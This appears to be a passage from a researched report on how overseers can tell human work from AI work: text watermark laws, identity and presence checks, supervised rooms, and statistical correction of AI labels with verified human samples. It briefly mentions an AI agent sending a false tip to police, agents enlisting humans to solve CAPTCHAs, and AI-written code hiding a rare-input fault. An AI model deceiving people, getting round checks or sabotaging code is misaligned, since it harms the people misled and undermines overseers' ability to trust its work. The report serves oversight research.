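A separate EU rule on visible labels requires people and organisations that publish AI text to disclose its origin only if the text informs the public about matters of public interest. Even then, they needn't label it if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says this review must be genuine and documented. An editor who secretly gives the review to a chatbot could produce the same documents, so it is hard to verify that a text qualifies for the exception. The rule doesn't cover an annotator's private submission to a developer.

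China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Depending on the service and type of content, companies must add a label that people can see or hear, and they must record the content's origin in the file's metadata. For text, the visible label can appear in or around the passage. The measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them. Online platforms must check posts for the metadata and label those that contain it. These rules suit published media better than annotation, because someone who copies a passage out of a chatbot can leave the label and metadata behind.

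California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after lawmakers delayed it from January. It requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool to check for them. It doesn't require marks on text, which matters most for AI oversight. The EU's rules cover text but currently leave most people without a detector.

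### Which oversight tasks would benefit

Watermarks work best on long written answers. A 300-word critique contains about 400 tokens, enough for textGrain to find 95% of unedited AI text in favourable conditions. A 40-word comment has only about 53 tokens. If 65% of them were green, the z-score would be about 2.2, too low to flag the comment.

A company could test a worker's comments together, because the counts of green tokens add up. Ten comments would have a combined z-score of about 6.9 if AI wrote them all with the same watermark. If AI wrote only 30% of them, the z-score would be about 2.1 for ten comments but 6.5 for a hundred. A high combined score would show that the worker had used AI somewhere, but not which comments AI wrote.

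Watermarks and signed metadata would do almost nothing to identify ratings made with AI. The logs suggested by the EU's code might hold better evidence if they included users' prompts, because an annotator who pastes two answers into a chatbot sends it a distinctive piece of text. But to find that text, the chatbot's owner would have to search private conversations on behalf of the annotator's employer. That would be a serious invasion of privacy to catch someone using a chatbot for a task that may pay a dollar.

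Peer reviews are usually long enough to test for a watermark, but large conferences need a very low false positive rate. Among 50,000 human-written reviews, a 1% rate would produce 500 false accusations, a 0.1% rate would produce 50, and the cutoff that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest would produce one or two. A watermark would be good evidence that a reviewer had broken ICML's strict rule, which banned all LLM use. But it couldn't show whether Claude had improved the reviewer's argument or supplied it, which matters under ICML's looser rule, because that rule allowed reviewers to polish their text with an LLM.

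Code is harder to watermark than prose because many tokens have to be exact. Once a programmer has begun a standard loop, there may be only one sensible way to continue it. Anthropic says comments within code leave more room for a mark. But a mark wouldn't show whether a person reviewed and understood the code, which is the concern behind the Linux kernel's sign-off rule.

Messages from AI agents need an open label more than a hidden watermark. The sentence quoted from Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police had ten words. If each were one token and all ten were green, the watermark's z-score would still be only 3.2. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act is more useful because it requires providers to design chatbots and agents that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI (DLA Piper, 2026). For forms like the police's, the machine-readable label discussed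 earlier would be even better.

### Should marking be compulsory?

Companies have had little reason to mark text voluntarily. OpenAI developed a text watermark before the EU required one but held it back, partly out of concern that it might hurt people who used ChatGPT for harmless purposes, including those who don't write in English, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. If only one company marks its text, it also risks losing customers to competitors. A law removes much of that disadvantage by applying to every company, and the Gemini trial suggests that marking text has little effect on its quality.

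Compulsory marking would also help developers keep human text separate from AI text in their training data, to avoid the gradual losses of variety described earlier. A watermark could identify some of the AI text that annotators submit as their own, even if nobody punishes them for it. It would still be useful if it missed some cases, since many people who use AI secretly probably paste its answers with few changes.

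The main objection to watermarks is that they catch honest people more easily than determined cheats. The Next Web (2026) made this argument and criticised Anthropic in August for not publishing false positive or false negative rates. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the related problem of press releases that people write themselves and then ask Claude to tidy or translate. If employers treat every mark as proof of full AI authorship, people will have a reason to avoid marked models even for permitted help. People who write in a second language could lose the most, because translation can leave a strong watermark on text that expresses their own ideas.

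That objection is a good reason not to punish people based on a watermark alone, but a weaker reason not to require watermarks. A watermark takes little effort to add and can provide better evidence about long text than a guess from its style. The current rules would help overseers more if organisations that buy human work had access to detectors, and if every developer had to publish error rates for short, edited and translated text. Those organisations would still need another way to check ratings, because a rater can copy an AI's opinion without copying any watermarked text, whatever the law requires.

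## Verifying human work, and how much of it is needed

A company that can't recognise AI work by looking at it can check the people it pays instead. A check might show that an account belongs to a real person, that somebody was present during the work, or that the person did the thinking. Oversight usually depends on the last of these, which is the hardest to show. The annotator in the wedding example could show her passport and sit in front of a webcam, and still paste the two answers into a chatbot and click A.

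| Check | What it shows | How the label could still come from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and selfie | A real person opened the account | She asks a chatbot, or lets an agent use the account |
| Personhood credential | A real person opened the account, whose name stays private | She asks a chatbot, or lets an agent use the account |
| Webcam or visual test | Somebody was there at that moment | She reads the answer off another screen |
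| Supervised room with supplied computers | She worked without her own devices | She smuggles in a phone |
| Record of typing, drafts and open windows | The work grew the way human work does | She retypes what her phone shows |
| Follow-up questions | She understands the answer | She studied the chatbot's reasons first |

### Who holds the account

An identity check usually compares an official document with a selfie or a short video. This makes it harder for one person to run many accounts or return after a ban. This helps because a few heavy users made most of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. Banning those users would stop most such submissions, but only if they couldn't open new accounts.

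Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that photo ID checks are getting weaker. AI can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and fraudsters can buy photos of real people holding their passports. The checks also collect too much information. A platform that only needs to know whether a worker is a real person ends up storing a name, a face and a passport number.

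The alternative they propose, a personhood credential, works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. This step relies on something offline, such as a visit or a passport.
2. The issuer puts a digital credential on the person's phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
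4. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same on that site and differs on every other. It can ban the person without learning their name, and neither the issuer nor other sites can follow them around.

The scheme relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. If a platform accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, a person can open at most three accounts with their own credentials. Someone who wanted 1,000 accounts for AI agents would need the credentials of at least 334 people.

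Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves gaps. A verified user of a dating site could hand the account to an AI agent, and they expect that a site that banned this would have trouble detecting it. They also expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI, to appear wherever one credential can unlock unlimited accounts.

The best-known system of this kind is World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that getting World's proof of humanity still requires a visit to an Orb, a device that scans people's eyes. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that World began offering its tools to banks in October, along with a way to verify AI agents. A bank wants to know that a real customer stands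 behind an agent, but an annotation company wants evidence that no agent was involved, which a World credential can't provide.

Requiring credentials would also exclude some people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Many of them belong to groups whose opinions are already scarce in training data. Issuers would gain power too, since one that wrongly withdrew a credential could cut a worker off from every platform that relied on it, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Some governments have restricted data collection by World, then called Worldcoin, for allegedly breaking local laws, though they later lifted some restrictions.

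### Whether somebody was there

A live video call used to be good evidence that somebody was present, but it is weaker evidence now. Adler and colleagues point to cases in which fraudsters used AI to impersonate executives and politicians on such calls.

Some newer tests exploit differences between human and machine vision. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025), in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, hid a number in a video of random black and white dots. The number and the background have the same texture but move differently, so people can see the number while the video plays, but any single frame looks like noise. Of 182 people on Prolific, 181 read the number correctly, taking 10.7 seconds on average. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all ten times, even after the researchers explained the trick.

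Those models are more than a year old. Bleeker and Gotsch acknowledge that a specialised program could find the number by comparing frames, and a current AI agent could probably write one. The test also excludes blind people. The researchers recommend a warning because they haven't studied whether the flickering dots could trigger seizures.

Other visual tests have mistaken many real people for AI. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports an internal trial at Prolific in which three optical illusions caught every AI agent but also flagged 29% of the human participants. Prolific sells a rival check, so it benefits when the alternatives look bad. But it had picked participants with its highest approval ratings, and less careful people might have done worse.

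Even a perfect visual test shows only that a human was present while it was being solved. The worker can open a chatbot afterwards, or solve the test for an agent and then let the agent finish the task. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) note in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* that some agents already ask a human for help when they meet a CAPTCHA.

A supervised room is much better, because it keeps AI out of reach for the whole task. In March 2026 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), whose exams qualify accountants around the world, went back to holding its scheduled exams in centres, except in countries where it has none. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cite concern about security "as technology evolves", and City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that ACCA found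 online exams too hard to police now that students have AI tools. ACCA's explanation includes no figures for cheating, so its decision is better evidence of what an experienced examiner fears than of how many students cheated.

In-person exams are harder on people who live far from a centre. PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports students' complaints that Northern Ireland has one centre, Devon and Cornwall have none, and one student faces a 280-mile round trip. ACCA says most students already used centres and that it can support disabled students there.

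Having people work in a supervised room doesn't remove every opportunity to cheat. Work that takes weeks is hard to supervise from start to finish, and Hong and colleagues couldn't stop participants from using AI at home during their biology trial. Rating chatbot answers is easier to supervise. If each comparison takes three minutes, ten people in a room can make 400 in two hours.

### Who did the thinking

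Long projects usually produce a record of how the work was done. A writer has drafts, notes and deleted paragraphs, and a programmer has failed attempts and a history of changes. A reviewer can look through these for signs that ideas developed along the way, which are better evidence of authorship than the finished text. Anders and colleagues also recommend logging pastes and switches between windows, but like the keystroke tests described earlier, these logs can miss someone who retypes an answer from a phone.

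Prolific sells a check of this kind for written answers. It combines evidence from more than 15 types of behaviour, including pasting and switching tabs. Gordon says that in the company's testing, 98.7% of the check's flags were right and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of human answers. Both figures can be true only if roughly 30% or more of the test answers involved AI. In a study where 1% of answers involve AI, at most 63% of flags would be right at the same false positive rate, even if the check caught every AI answer.

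Storing records also puts workers at risk. In April 2026 Mercor, the supplier of AI trainers mentioned earlier, confirmed a security breach. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of its data. The group published samples that included two videos, apparently of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer questions about these claims. According to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), at least seven class actions followed, over data that included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. Workers can't change their biometrics as they would a stolen password. A company can reduce this risk by checking records as they arrive and deleting them soon afterwards,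 but it then has less evidence if a worker disputes an accusation.

An annotator's clicks leave almost no evidence of whether she or an AI chose between two answers, so a reviewer may have to question her. If the answers advised a man on what to say to his sister, the reviewer could ask what answer A suggested, or what would have made her choose B. She could also judge the same pair again a week later with the order reversed. If AI produced 5% of her labels, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If AI produced 30%, the sample will almost certainly include one.

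Even when a reviewer asks about the right label, the answers may not show whether the person chose it themselves. If the conversation happens online, a chatbot can suggest replies. Even in person, someone who read the chatbot's reasons carefully may explain the choice well, while someone who made an honest judgement days earlier may have forgotten it. Follow-up questions mostly test understanding, which is enough when a programmer has to take responsibility for code, because the reviewer wants to know whether the programmer understands it now. For a preference or an unaided test score, the reviewer also needs to know where the answer came from.

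The most convincing way to verify that people produced the labels is to have identity-checked workers do the labeling in a supervised room, on supplied computers, with random spot questions. This would usually be too expensive to do for every label, since 10,000 comparisons at three minutes each would take 500 hours in the room.

### Correcting AI labels with a few hundred human ones

A developer may not need to buy that many. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. Here the predictions are AI labels, and the trusted measurements are a verified human sample, a small set of judgements made under conditions that establish that people made them unaided. The estimate is

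AI average on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on the verified items

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers people would find acceptable. An AI judge labels 10,000 answers and accepts 62% of them. The developer picks 400 of these at random and has people judge them in a supervised room. The AI accepts 248 of the 400 (also 62%), while people accept 220 (55%). They disagree on 60 answers (15%), of which the AI alone accepts 44 and people alone accept 16. The AI's acceptance rate on this sample is seven percentage points higher than people's, so the developer subtracts 7 from 62 and estimates that people would accept 55% of all 10,000 answers.

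The AI labels make the estimate more precise, even though people alone also gave 55%. By chance, the 400 could easily include too many bad answers. If the AI had accepted 60% of them and people 53%, the human labels alone would give an estimate of 53%. But the AI labels would show that these answers were slightly worse than the other 9,600, and the combined estimate would still be 62 − 7 = 55%.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

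√(variance of the human − AI differences / number of verified items + variance of the AI labels / number of AI labels)

The difference is −1 on 44 items, +1 on 16 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.145. The variance of the AI labels is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The standard error is √(0.145/400 + 0.236/10,000), or about 2.0 percentage points. With the 400 human labels alone, it would be √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or about 2.5 points. Reaching 2.0 points with only human labels would take about 640. The extra 240 would cost $2,400 at $10 each, the top of Lambert's range for an ordinary human comparison, while 10,000 AI labels cost less than $100.

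How many verified labels the developer needs depends mostly on how precise the answer has to be. This table keeps the 10,000 AI labels and the same pattern of disagreement:

| 95% margin of error | Verified labels needed with AI labels | Human labels needed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | about 230 | about 380 |
| ±3 points | about 690 | about 1,060 |
| ±2 points | about 1,800 | about 2,380 |

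Buying more AI labels soon stops helping. With a million of them, the 400 verified labels would still be worth only about 680.

### When the AI labels help less

The saving depends on how closely the AI labels match the human ones. In the example, if people and the AI disagreed on more than about 24% of answers, this method would be less precise than ignoring the AI. A refined version avoids most of this problem by giving the AI labels less weight when they are less informative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when AI labels are plentiful, the refined version saves a share of human labels roughly equal to the squared correlation between the human and AI scores. The correlation in the example is 0.70, so the saving is nearly half, and the 400 human labels would give about as much precision as 750 without the AI. Gao and colleagues tested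 the method on six datasets of machine translations. Even an AI judge that consistently preferred the worse translation would save some labels, because the method would reverse its scores.

The weight is an estimate, however, and can be wrong when the sample is small. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that the refined version does worse than human labels alone when the correlation is too low for the number of human labels. A developer with 30 verified labels and a mediocre AI judge would probably get a better estimate without the judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the sample size, and warns that planners who treat predictions as the truth will collect too few human labels.

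The savings are smallest for new models that may be better than the judge, which is where overseers would most like them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can cut the human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

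Suppose a new model gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, the judge grading it gets 85% right, and their errors are independent. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees, which happens on 22% of questions. In 61% of those cases the new model is right and the judge is wrong, so the judge's marks are a poor guide to which answers are mistakes.

### How the correction goes wrong

The correction relies completely on the verified sample. If some of the 400 human labels secretly come from the same AI, the measured gap between people and the AI shrinks:

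| Share of the 400 copied from the AI | Measured disagreement | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 55.0% | 2.0 points |
| 30% | 10.5% | 57.1% | 1.7 points |
| All | 0% | 62.0% | 0.5 points |

The estimate becomes less accurate even as its reported precision improves. Sehgal and colleagues found a 1% rate of AI use on Prolific. At that rate, the estimate would be off by less than a tenth of a point, and ordinary workers might be good enough. But nobody has published a rate for the contractors who train commercial models, so a developer has good reason to pay for the supervised room.

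AI labels can also get into the trusted set openly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly compare one model with another. Readers can discount those figures because the paper discloses this, but they couldn't if contractors had secretly used a model to label the same 39.

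Honest human labels can still mislead if the labeled items don't represent the rest. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are long, and the AI overrates long answers by 12 points and short ones by 2. If the developer saves time by giving people only short answers, the correction will be 2 points instead of 7, and the estimate will be 60%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the chance of an item getting a human label depends on the unknown answer itself, every estimate is biased, including one that uses only the human labels. The safest approach is to let a random number generator choose which items people label.

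If the aim is to learn what the public thinks, the raters also have to be representative. Choosing answers at random doesn't correct the bias if all the raters live near a test centre and have a free afternoon. A developer could send supervisors to more places, or weight the results by age and region, but weighting can't recover the views of groups that never took part.

Song and colleagues also warn against using the same human labels to train the AI judge and to measure its errors. If a developer uses the 400 for both, the judge will look more accurate than it is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction that works for one model may not work for another. If the judge is 7 points too generous to model A and fair to model B, subtracting 7 points from both scores makes B look worse than it is. Developers therefore need a separate set of verified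 labels for each model they evaluate.

The method also corrects only the average, not the individual labels. The developer in the example learns that the AI is too generous overall, but not which of the other 9,600 labels are wrong. That is enough to report how often people find the chatbot's answers acceptable. But a reward model learns from individual labels, so a developer training one would still have to look for the AI's blind spots, as described earlier.

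### Checks that ignore who did the work

Some people would say that most of this effort is misplaced, and that overseers should judge work only by checks that ignore its origin, such as tests, proofs and measured outcomes. On this view, if a bridge design can bear every load it will carry, it doesn't matter who drew it. Such checks don't require monitoring people by webcam or accusing anyone of cheating. They catch human mistakes as well as AI ones, and they keep working however well AI imitates people.

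*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues that when AI agents improve themselves, deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict on the same work, should limit what an AI judge can approve. For code, this could mean running a set of tests and rejecting any change that fails one, even if the AI judge approves it.

This works very well when someone can state exactly what counts as success, as with the computer-checked proofs described earlier. If a program that calculates tax gets 300 randomly chosen past cases right, its owner can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 1% of similar cases wrong. If a change is supposed to make a program faster, timing the program before and after the change can show whether it did.

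But a test covers only what somebody thought to test. The tax program could pass all 300 cases and still fail under next year's rules, or contain a deliberate fault that only one rare input triggers. If the AI that wrote the program also wrote the tests, it may have misread the law both times. So a person still has to decide whether the tests measure the right thing, and it matters whether that person thought about it or asked the same AI. Tests are still a big improvement, because a supervisor can watch someone check two pages of test cases much more easily than 4,000 lines of code.

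A company may also wait years to learn whether a strategy worked, and it never sees what the rejected strategy would have done. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, uses expert judgement for this reason and concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess models on open-ended tasks. It acknowledges that another group of experts would give somewhat different scores, and that testing later models would mean repeating the study after the original experts were no longer available.

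When a developer wants to know which of two responses people prefer, origin-blind checks, which test work without considering whether a human or an AI produced it, have nothing to measure. For example, no test can show that four warm paragraphs to a sister about a missed wedding are better than three plain sentences. Measuring an outcome, such as how the sister felt when she read the message, only replaces one person's reaction with another's.

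A developer can still save money by using origin-blind checks wherever they work. If programs can check 6,000 of the 10,000 answers, people need to judge a random sample of only the other 4,000.

An unaided baseline can't use this shortcut, because a program can mark a virologist's answers but can't tell whether the virologist worked without AI.
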